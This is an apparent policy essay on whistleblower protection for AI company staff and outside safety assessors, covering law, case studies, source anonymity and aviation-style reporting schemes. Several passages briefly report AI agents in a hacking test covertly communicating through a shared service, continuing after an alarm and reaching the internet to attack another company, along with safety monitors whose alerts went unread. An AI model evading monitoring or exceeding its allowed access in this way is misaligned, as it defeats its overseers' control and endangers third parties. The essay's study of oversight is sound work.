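| California SB 53 | "Covered employees", whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit, lawyers' fees, court orders to stop retaliation |
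| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government or law enforcement agency, superior, or colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit; fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | People with a work connection, including contractors, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, or an authority such as the AI Office; the public in limited circumstances | Set by national law; the employer must justify its treatment of the whistleblower |
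| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers | Attorney general, regulators, Congress, superior | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

California's SB 53 doesn't make clear who counts as a covered employee. It refers to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide. An engineer who handles monitoring alerts has a good claim to be covered, much stronger than that of a researcher on another team who hears about the alerts in conversation.

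SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, even though AI companies often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill covered them, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the amendments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes for narrowing who qualifies. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. If one of METR's staff found that a company had misrepresented its test results and told the attorney general, SB 53 wouldn't stop the company from ending METR's access.

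SB 53's rules on proof are stronger. Retaliation is usually hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to another reason for a dismissal. For example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that reporting a danger contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

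SB 53 requires an internal channel only at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered employees must be able to use it anonymously, and the company must tell the sender each month what it is doing about the report. These updates are a good idea because they let employees find out that a report has stalled while there is still time to go elsewhere. Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real. An employee who sends an honest but poorly supported report could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

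In the EU, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use the AI Office's whistleblower tool (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection for reports about the AI Act was not due to start until 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). Anyone who used the tool before then risked retaliation (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

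The EU Whistleblower Directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and generally to give feedback within three months. If no appropriate action follows, the whistleblower may go public and keep their protection. They may also go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. California offers nothing comparable. But EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, which probably wouldn't protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco. That engineer could use the AI Office's inbox, but would have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

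As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower protections in law written for AI company staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on whistleblowers.

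Grassley's bill protects people who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a whistleblower would have to prove in court both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They also object that the bill leaves out violations of state law, where most American AI rules are, and doesn't protect people's immigration status. An engineer on a work visa who loses their job may have to leave the country.

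### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's protection depends heavily on whether the company's safety framework promises that staff will review every alert. If it does, any employee who reports the unread alerts is protected, because leaving them unread probably violates SB 53. If it doesn't, the danger is the same, but only covered employees are protected, and only if the danger is large enough.

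SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who reports a serious danger to a single person.

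Staff can't realistically make this calculation in advance. An OpenAI engineer who saw the alert of 27 June 2026 might have worried that the agents would attack another company. The agents did, but nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to show that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government before the attack.

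Grassley's bill would close much of this gap, because it covers any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could reasonably worry that this would turn every internal disagreement about risk into a legal dispute, since many people in the industry think the technology itself may be catastrophic and almost anyone could claim to be warning of a danger. The word "specific" should exclude most such claims. It would probably exclude Coxon's complaint about a race to superintelligence, but not a report that a particular team closes a particular monitor's alerts unread before releases. Courts have been interpreting the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, because it comes from the law that protects federal employees.

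### What companies publish, and what their staff believe

Few outsiders can judge how well the companies' own channels work. AIWI's *AI Companies* rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral on how open they were about these channels. All six said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and only after the dispute over its exit agreements. None published results, such as how many reports it had received, what happened to them, or how many of the people who made them had since left. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

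AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven frontier developers disclosed about their whistleblowing policies and found that the policies varied widely in what staff could report, how they protected staff, and how independent the reviewers were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives companies' own answers about who receives reports. One company's recipients included board members, a dedicated ethics officer and an independent third party. The Institute also asked whether former employees and contractors had fewer channels or less protection than current staff, which matters because many of the industry's warnings come from people who have left.

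Ratings based on documents can make a company look better than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft at 75% for having a "strong speak-up culture". It quoted as evidence one sentence from Microsoft's framework, which said that staff could report concerns through existing channels, anonymously if they wished and with protection from retaliation. The sentence may be true, but it doesn't show whether staff use or trust the channels.

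AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at AI companies and reported that a large share of them didn't know about or understand their companies' internal whistleblowing systems. One person who answered its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned if someone had taken the training on whistleblowing. If that is right, staff at that company couldn't use the training to learn how to report a problem without attracting attention.

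This evidence is thin because AIWI didn't say how many people it had interviewed or what "a large share" meant, and because people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably less trusting than their colleagues. AIWI and Coventry University have developed a more systematic survey, which is open to employees of six developers. It asks whether staff know where to take a concern and what stops them from raising one. AIWI plans to publish a report.

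The survey also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity convincingly. AIWI tells staff that it collects no metadata, but the same page also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to screen out impostors. This probably refers to something harmless, such as how long people take to finish. But an employee deciding whether to trust the survey would notice the contradiction, especially since the most frightened people are likely to be the ones who read the small print.

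### Evidence from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first brought each one to light. Excluding frauds that management itself revealed, employees exposed about 17%, compared with 7% for the SEC and 10% for auditors, who had regular access to the companies' books.

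In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a lower rate of retaliation, 57–67%, in 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. Between 43% and 57% of these whistleblowers suffered damage to their careers, and four of the 30 received death threats.

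In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation and more than 80% made their last one there, so some moved from internal to external routes. At least two-thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem. Even so, where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years. A frontier AI company might replace the model in question several times in that period.

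Both studies cover only people whose reports became known, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how many employees saw a fraud and kept quiet, or complained once and gave up. Famous cases may also involve unusually harsh retaliation, partly because harsh retaliation makes news. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker attribute to how they chose their cases. In AIWI's recent list of AI cases, by contrast, 16 insiders are anonymous and six are named.

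Internal reports are much more common than public ones. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. Firms whose staff made more internal reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and settlements about 20% smaller over the next three years.

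This suggests that an assessor shouldn't be reassured when a company receives very few reports. It doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble in other ways. Many hotline reports also concern disputes between colleagues rather than dangers to the public. An assessor would learn more by asking how many reports came in per 100 employees, how many were about safety, and how those figures compare with other AI companies'. At the moment, the assessor would have to ask for these figures privately.

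### Paying people to report

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases.

Dyck and colleagues found signs that rewards lead employees to expose fraud. Health care employees are much more likely than those in other industries to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act, because the government buys a lot of health care. They exposed 41% of the frauds in their industry, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the SEC's reward programme affected to different degrees, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22%.

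Offering money might put off people who would have reported for moral reasons. At least 87% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while money played a part for 27%, though rewards were rarely available. Experiments have had mixed results. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond to wrongdoing under different legal rules, and found that offering money sometimes made people less willing to report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used real payments in a laboratory and found that rewards increased reporting without weakening other motives much. The second result deserves somewhat more weight because participants had money at stake, rather than only predicting what they would do.

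The harder problem for AI is that an engineer who reports a lawful danger, however serious, would get no reward because there would be no penalty to share. Even if the company had broken the law, the reward might be too small. A 10–30% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, whereas Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. A reward programme for AI would need either much larger fines or a separate fund that could pay for useful warnings whether or not anyone had broken the law. Whoever ran the fund would have to decide which warnings were useful, which would be difficult when the disaster someone warned about never happened.

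### Why silence is weak evidence

Whistleblower reports give a distorted picture of a company. The law encourages people to report violations, so assessors will hear less about dangers that break no law. People with a grievance also have an extra reason to speak, but that doesn't make them wrong. Someone may well have a grievance because a manager punished them for raising the problem.

People who can afford to lose their jobs are also more likely to come forward. A senior researcher with savings and several job offers can take a risk that a contractor or an engineer on a visa can't. Many staff wait until they have left, when their knowledge starts to go out of date. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reasons for it, is unlikely to have reassured the people still working there.

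A simple calculation shows how little silence reveals. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that a company is as likely as not to have a serious hidden problem. Let *d* be the chance that such a problem would produce a report that reaches the assessor within a year, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if there is no problem. If the year passes without a report, the chance that there is a problem is:

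(1 − *d*) / ((1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*))

If a report arrives, the chance is *d* / (*d* + *f*). The table assumes a false alarm rate of 2%. The figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *d* or *f* for an AI company.

| Chance that a serious problem produces a report (*d*) | Chance of a problem after a year of silence | Chance of a problem after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
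| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 80% | 17% | 98% |

With a poor channel, a year of silence should lower the assessor's estimate only from 50% to 45%. A company that wants its staff's silence to reassure outsiders therefore has a reason to improve its channels and publish evidence that staff use them.

The 2% false alarm rate may be too low, given how many people at AI companies disagree about risk. But even if it were 10%, a report would still raise the assessor's estimate from 50% to 67% in the first row, which is enough to justify asking questions, though not to accuse a company of anything.

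A biased channel can therefore still be very useful for deciding where to look. If the engineer tells an assessor which monitor the team ignores and roughly when, the assessor can ask the company how long staff spent on each alert in the month before each of its last three releases. The assessor would be wise to request the same figures from several teams, so that the request doesn't point to the engineer. If the logs show that people read the alerts carefully, the check has taken only a few hours of the company's time. If they show hundreds of alerts closed within seconds of each other, the assessor no longer needs to rely on the engineer's word.

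## Protecting staff who speak to outsiders

An assessor can follow up a secret tip without exposing the engineer who gave it, as long as the company doesn't know the two have spoken. But the company usually knows, because it has arranged, or at least tolerates, most conversations between its staff and assessors. Staff can lose their jobs over these conversations too.

When a company assigns someone to deal with an assessor, that person's name is on the paperwork and their messages are on record. If the company later dislikes something the assessor has learned, it is likely to suspect that person first. Conversations can also go beyond what the company approved without anyone noticing. An engineer with approval to discuss one test may get a question about another and have to decide on the spot whether to answer. Some contact is a normal part of working in a small field. Safety researchers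 at different organisations write papers together and comment on each other's drafts, and few consult a lawyer each time. Whistleblower laws do little to protect any of these people, because explaining a log file to an assessor such as METR isn't a report of danger or lawbreaking.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the team.

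According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three fired researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that advise OpenAI or oversee its work. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied being the source of a 1 September article in *The Information* about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They wrote that what OpenAI was saying about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

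Each of them also gave their own account on social media, and Forlini (2026) collected these accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang's case seems to have been about something else. She said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never finished doing so.

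Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

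OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that this was a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what they had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI praised the three for their willingness to speak up and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

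Reports later in the month said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators, on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If so, OpenAI had a new reason to worry about leaks in general.

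Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also asked what the three staff members had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to dismiss them. They wanted answers by 13 November.

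### What OpenAI has and hasn't explained

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it cited its rules on information, or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke those rules and whether safety had anything to do with the dismissals.

Their statements conflict less than they seem to. The researchers say they never shared *confidential* information with anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI says they mishandled *sensitive* information, which someone can do without sharing it, for instance by reading an email account they no longer need. Balesni could also have removed everything he considered sensitive but left in something OpenAI considered sensitive. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to *Fortune*, but that doesn't amount to denying what Korbak says he was told.

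OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had sent three outside researchers a document about safety and security planning, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. This is only his account, but it shows how someone can check a document carefully and still break a rule that doesn't define "sensitive".

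By the end of October 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly which rules the three broke, what the information was or who received it. The dates of the Signal chats also matter, because Greenblatt worked for Redwood but investigated the break-in under contract to METR. A message to him in early August might have been part of Korbak's job, but the same message in September might not have been.

An employer can have good reasons for not publishing its case against former staff, such as their privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. If the information really was secret, describing it could also do further damage. But whether or not the dismissals were fair, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can only be sure of not repeating it if they avoid outsiders altogether. The letter is weak evidence that staff have started doing this, because its authors no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest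 in the claim. Still, METR's next contact at OpenAI will probably answer questions less freely than Korbak did.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates the companies' control. Reporters revealed the emails in which two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, though those employees were also taking a risk.

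### Rules for a company's contact

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns, which protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or the company's own rules. Such a policy is more useful to someone making a complaint than to someone in Korbak's position, who mostly needs to know whether he can answer a question an investigator has just asked.

An assessor can ask the company to settle this in writing before work starts, and to give the contact and the assessor the same text. It is better for the text to cover specific situations that are likely to come up, because general phrases such as "use good judgement" won't help if the two sides later disagree about what good judgement required.

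| Situation | A rule the contact could follow |
|---|---|
| The assessor asks what an entry means in a log that the company has handed over | Answer freely, in writing or in person |
| An honest answer would mention an earlier incident outside the agreed scope | Tell the assessor that there is more to say, and pass the question to a named manager, who must reply to the assessor within two working days |
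| The contact wants a researcher elsewhere to comment on a draft | Send only the exact version that a named reviewer has approved in writing |
| An investigator sends a message on Signal | Use Signal only to arrange meetings; discuss the work in a channel that keeps its messages |
| The assessor's report is out, and an investigator who also works for another group has one more question | Check the end date in the contract; after that date, treat the investigator like any other outsider |

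The Signal rule exists because disappearing messages can look like concealment, even when people use them for security. They protect a conversation if someone steals a phone, and many people who work on sensitive subjects use them by default. But a company that later wants to know what an employee said will find no messages, and may assume the employee had something to hide. The company may also have a legal duty to keep work messages if it is facing a lawsuit or an investigation. An employee who can produce the messages has a much better defence.

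The rules should also cover mistakes. A company could promise that a contact who accidentally shares too much, and promptly says so, will at most lose the role of contact. If it dismisses a contact during an assessment or soon afterwards, it could agree to give the person its reasons in writing and to let the assessor report the dismissal. A company determined to find a pretext could still do so, but the pretext would be easier to spot.

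Detailed rules about what staff may discuss can make them more cautious, because they may start to treat anything unlisted as forbidden. Korbak may well have told METR useful things that no lawyer would have listed. To limit this problem, the contract could let the contact discuss anything the assessor has a right to see, unless the company has excluded it by name.

### How harmless details identify a source

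Other staff speak on condition that the company won't learn what they said. Leaving out their names isn't enough. Suppose an assessor's report says, "A researcher who worked on the project saw the test result before release, and was in the meeting where managers decided not to act on it." Even if the company employs 400 researchers, it could probably identify this one, because few of them would fit that description.

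| Detail | Researchers it fits |
|---|---|
| Works at the company as a researcher | 400 |
| Worked on the project | 30 |
| Saw the test result before release | 6 |
| Was in the meeting | 2 |

The company can combine details that the assessor might have considered separately and found harmless. It can narrow the possible sources to two people in a few minutes using its staff list, its record of who opened the file and the calendar invitation for the meeting. One of the two never spoke to the assessor, but may now come under suspicion as well.

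A few personal details can also identify people in large datasets. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postcode, sex and date of birth. A later study put the figure at 63%.

Counting the people who fit a description can also make a source look safer than they are, because managers may not suspect everyone equally. Suppose the assessor leaves out the meeting, so that six researchers fit, and one of them is a well-known critic of the company's safety work. If managers think the critic is nine times as likely to have talked as each of the other five, they will put the chance that it was the critic at 9/14, or 64%, even if someone else talked.

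Checking a claim can also expose its source. In 2017 *The Intercept*, a news site, gave the US government a copy of a leaked National Security Agency (NSA) report to find out whether it was genuine. According to the FBI, the NSA found that six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, apparently about a podcast. She was the source and went to prison. An assessor who asks a company to confirm a remark similarly risks exposing the person who made it.

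### Making a source harder to identify

The simplest precaution is to leave out details, starting with those that most narrow down who the source could be and matter least to the reader. In the example, readers need to know that managers saw the result and did nothing, but not that the source was in the room. It is enough to write "Managers knew about the result before release," a fact that up to 30 people on the project might have heard.

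Delaying a report helps protect the source when knowledge is spreading within the company. If the team presents its result to 60 colleagues in March, and a report mentions the result in April, the source could be any of 60 people instead of six. But delay is a bad idea if the company is about to release a dangerous model. In that case, the assessor should tell the source how exposed they would be and let them decide.

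Combining several people's accounts protects each of them. An assessor could publish a claim about how staff behave only if at least five interviewees have described the behaviour, and give only totals. But even totals can reveal what one person said. If a draft says that four of 11 interviewees had seen a problem, and the final version says five of 12, anyone who knows who was interviewed in between can tell that this person reported the problem. It is safer to update the figures after several new interviews than after each one.

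Documents offer better protection, because the assessor can cite a file without mentioning the source. But the request for the file mustn't give the source away. One way to prevent this is to agree at the start on a standard list of files to share, such as every safety test result from the past six months and the minutes of every release meeting. The assessor then already has the file when a source mentions it, or can request it as one of 50 files. Where no document exists, the assessor may have to use the remark only as a lead and not publish it.

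Assessors also need to protect their own notes. They should label interview notes with a code, such as "R7", and keep the list that links codes to names in a separate place that only one or two people can open. They should destroy the list as soon as nobody needs to go back to the interviewees. This limits the damage from a theft or a careless email, but assessors shouldn't promise interviewees more protection than they can deliver. Codes don't help much if the notes include identifying details, such as the fact that R7 runs the weekend monitoring rota, and a court could order the assessor to hand over whatever still exists.

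The source should see any passage based on their account before the company does. They can spot identifying details that the assessor might miss, such as a phrase like "the usual noise" that only one person on the team uses.

### How American aviation protects people who report mistakes

These precautions all depend on one assessor's care and judgement, whereas aviation has a permanent system. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

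The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA knows a lot about flying and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and works like this:

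1. **Someone sends a report.** Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use the system. They put their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form, so a report is confidential but not anonymous.
2. **Analysts read it.** Many are retired pilots and controllers. If they see an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. **They ask questions.** An analyst can phone the reporter to fill in gaps, which would be impossible with an anonymous note.
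4. **NASA removes the identity.** It stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, so the reporter has proof of having filed and NASA no longer has the name. Analysts also blur other details. The database usually gives the month but not the day, and a six-hour period instead of the exact time, and it doesn't name the airline.
5. **NASA publishes what it has learned,** in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

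The FAA may not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot can show that they filed a report within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed yet.

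The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or conduct showing that a pilot is unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. Without these exceptions, someone could deliberately do something dangerous and escape punishment by filing a form.

ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total, but nobody can use them to work out how often something happens. If reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway rose from 300 to 450 in a year, pilots might be making the mistake more often. It's also possible that a newsletter article reminded them to report it, or that the FAA got better at catching it and more pilots wanted the protection that reporting gives. Two pilots on the same flight may also both file reports. NASA warns that its counts show only the minimum number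 of events. The reports are very good at showing how a mistake happens, but an assessor who wants to know how common it is needs a survey or the logs.

### The British railway scheme

Britain's railways use a scheme called CIRAS, which began at ScotRail in 1996 with researchers from the University of Strathclyde. The government extended it across the national network after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killing 31 people. One driver had passed a red signal that was hard to see, and other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

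A worker contacts CIRAS by phone, text or online form, and CIRAS staff discuss the concern with the worker. The staff then write a version without identifying details and send it to the company responsible. The company replies in writing, and CIRAS passes the reply on to the worker. CIRAS handles a few hundred reports a year. Many are about continuing conditions, such as tiring shift patterns, rather than single mistakes.

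The two schemes protect people from different things. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, so the FAA's promise matters most to them. CIRAS can't offer immunity. It protects railway workers from their employers by not telling the employer who they are. Hiding a worker's identity is hard because the employer reads the report and knows its own staff. But workers do get an answer, while a pilot who writes to NASA may never learn whether anyone acted on the report.

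An AI company engineer is in much the same position as the railway worker, since their employer is most likely to punish them. But much of what the engineer knows is technical and concerns single events, so the aviation model suits it better.

### What an AI version would need

An AI scheme could borrow from both.

| | Aviation (ASRS) | British rail (CIRAS) | An AI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | An independent body within the rail industry | A public body that neither regulates AI companies nor sells to them |
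| Who pays | The government | Member companies | The government, so that a company can't weaken the scheme by leaving |
| Protection | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes | The worker's identity stays secret | Secret identity, plus a promise from employers not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly |
| What happens to a report | Alerts, a public database and a newsletter | The company has to reply | A reply from the company, and public lessons once several reports are similar |
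| Exclusions | Accidents, crimes, incompetence | Mainly emergencies, which need a faster route | Deliberate sabotage, theft of model weights, emergencies |

Companies would also have to let staff report to the scheme despite their confidentiality agreements, or a law would have to override those agreements. The law should also keep the scheme's records out of lawsuits. Otherwise anyone suing an AI company would try to get them, and engineers would stop reporting.

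The promise not to punish people would be much weaker in AI than in aviation. The FAA can waive a penalty because it is the body that imposes it. In AI the employer decides, and most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. A company could honour the promise on paper and still dismiss an engineer for speaking to outsiders by citing something else.

Analysts would also be hard to find. NASA can recruit retired captains whose experience will stay useful for years, but few people have retired from frontier AI companies, and many who have left still own shares in their old employer. Their knowledge may also be out of date within a year.

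The biggest difficulty is the small number of employers. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have a pilot's licence, and many airlines fly the same aircraft on the same routes, so NASA can remove the airline's name from a report and it will still help any crew flying a Boeing 737. Suppose one of OpenAI's on-call staff had reported the alert of 27 June 2026 to such a scheme, writing that agents in a hacking test were using a shared software service as a message board and that responders had let the test continue. Anyone who had worked on the alert would have recognised the report, even without OpenAI's name. A version vague enough to protect the person who reported it might mention only that staff at an AI company didn't stop a test after an alarm, which isn't enough detail for anyone to act on.

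The scheme could withhold the detailed version from the company and send it anonymously to a regulator that can already request alert logs. The regulator could then request every large developer's logs for the same month. This would protect the engineer fairly well, but it would be slow, which matters because the agents reached the internet 11 days after the alert.

A reporting scheme would work better if it covered more employers. Thousands of businesses now run AI agents, and their staff see agents ignore restrictions or misuse passwords. Reports from all of them would be easier to disguise and would show how such failures usually begin. But those businesses use models that developers have already released. No scheme can hide a source very well when only one company has the model and perhaps 50 people work on it.

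## How accurate staff are about their own company

An engineer who trusts an assessor enough to speak freely can still be wrong. Honest people misremember, generalise from a few cases and guess at causes, and they are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose an engineer who handles a safety monitor's alerts tells an assessor four things:

- "I closed eleven alerts on Friday without opening them."
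- "We normally read them all."
- "We fell behind because the new monitor raises too many false alarms."
- "Nothing serious will get past us before the release."

The engineer could have observed the closed alerts directly. They would need a count over many weeks to know what the team normally does. The explanation depends on what would have happened with a quieter monitor, which nobody saw, and the forecast depends on future events.

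### Events, habits and reasons

People describe single events fairly accurately. In psychologists' tests of interviewing techniques, more than four in five of the details witnesses gave were correct. An assessor can also check many of the details staff give about an event against logs.

People are much worse at describing their own habits. In *Teaching hospital medical staff to handwash* (1996), James Tibballs asked doctors in an Australian intensive care unit how often they washed their hands before touching a patient. On average they estimated 73% of the time, but observers counted 9%. The doctors probably weren't lying, since people notice when they wash their hands but not when they forget. An engineer who closes an alert unread is likely to forget it too.

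Staff can also be wrong about safeguards they take for granted. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in their coverage of chemical and biological weapons. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. During those months, an employee could have sincerely told an assessor that the classifiers covered everything they should.

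Staff find it even harder to report accurately why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. An engineer who explains why a test continued after an alarm may likewise give a reason that did not drive the decision, so it is best to treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

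### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management put it near 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

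The shuttle made 135 flights before NASA retired it in 2011, and two ended in disaster. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

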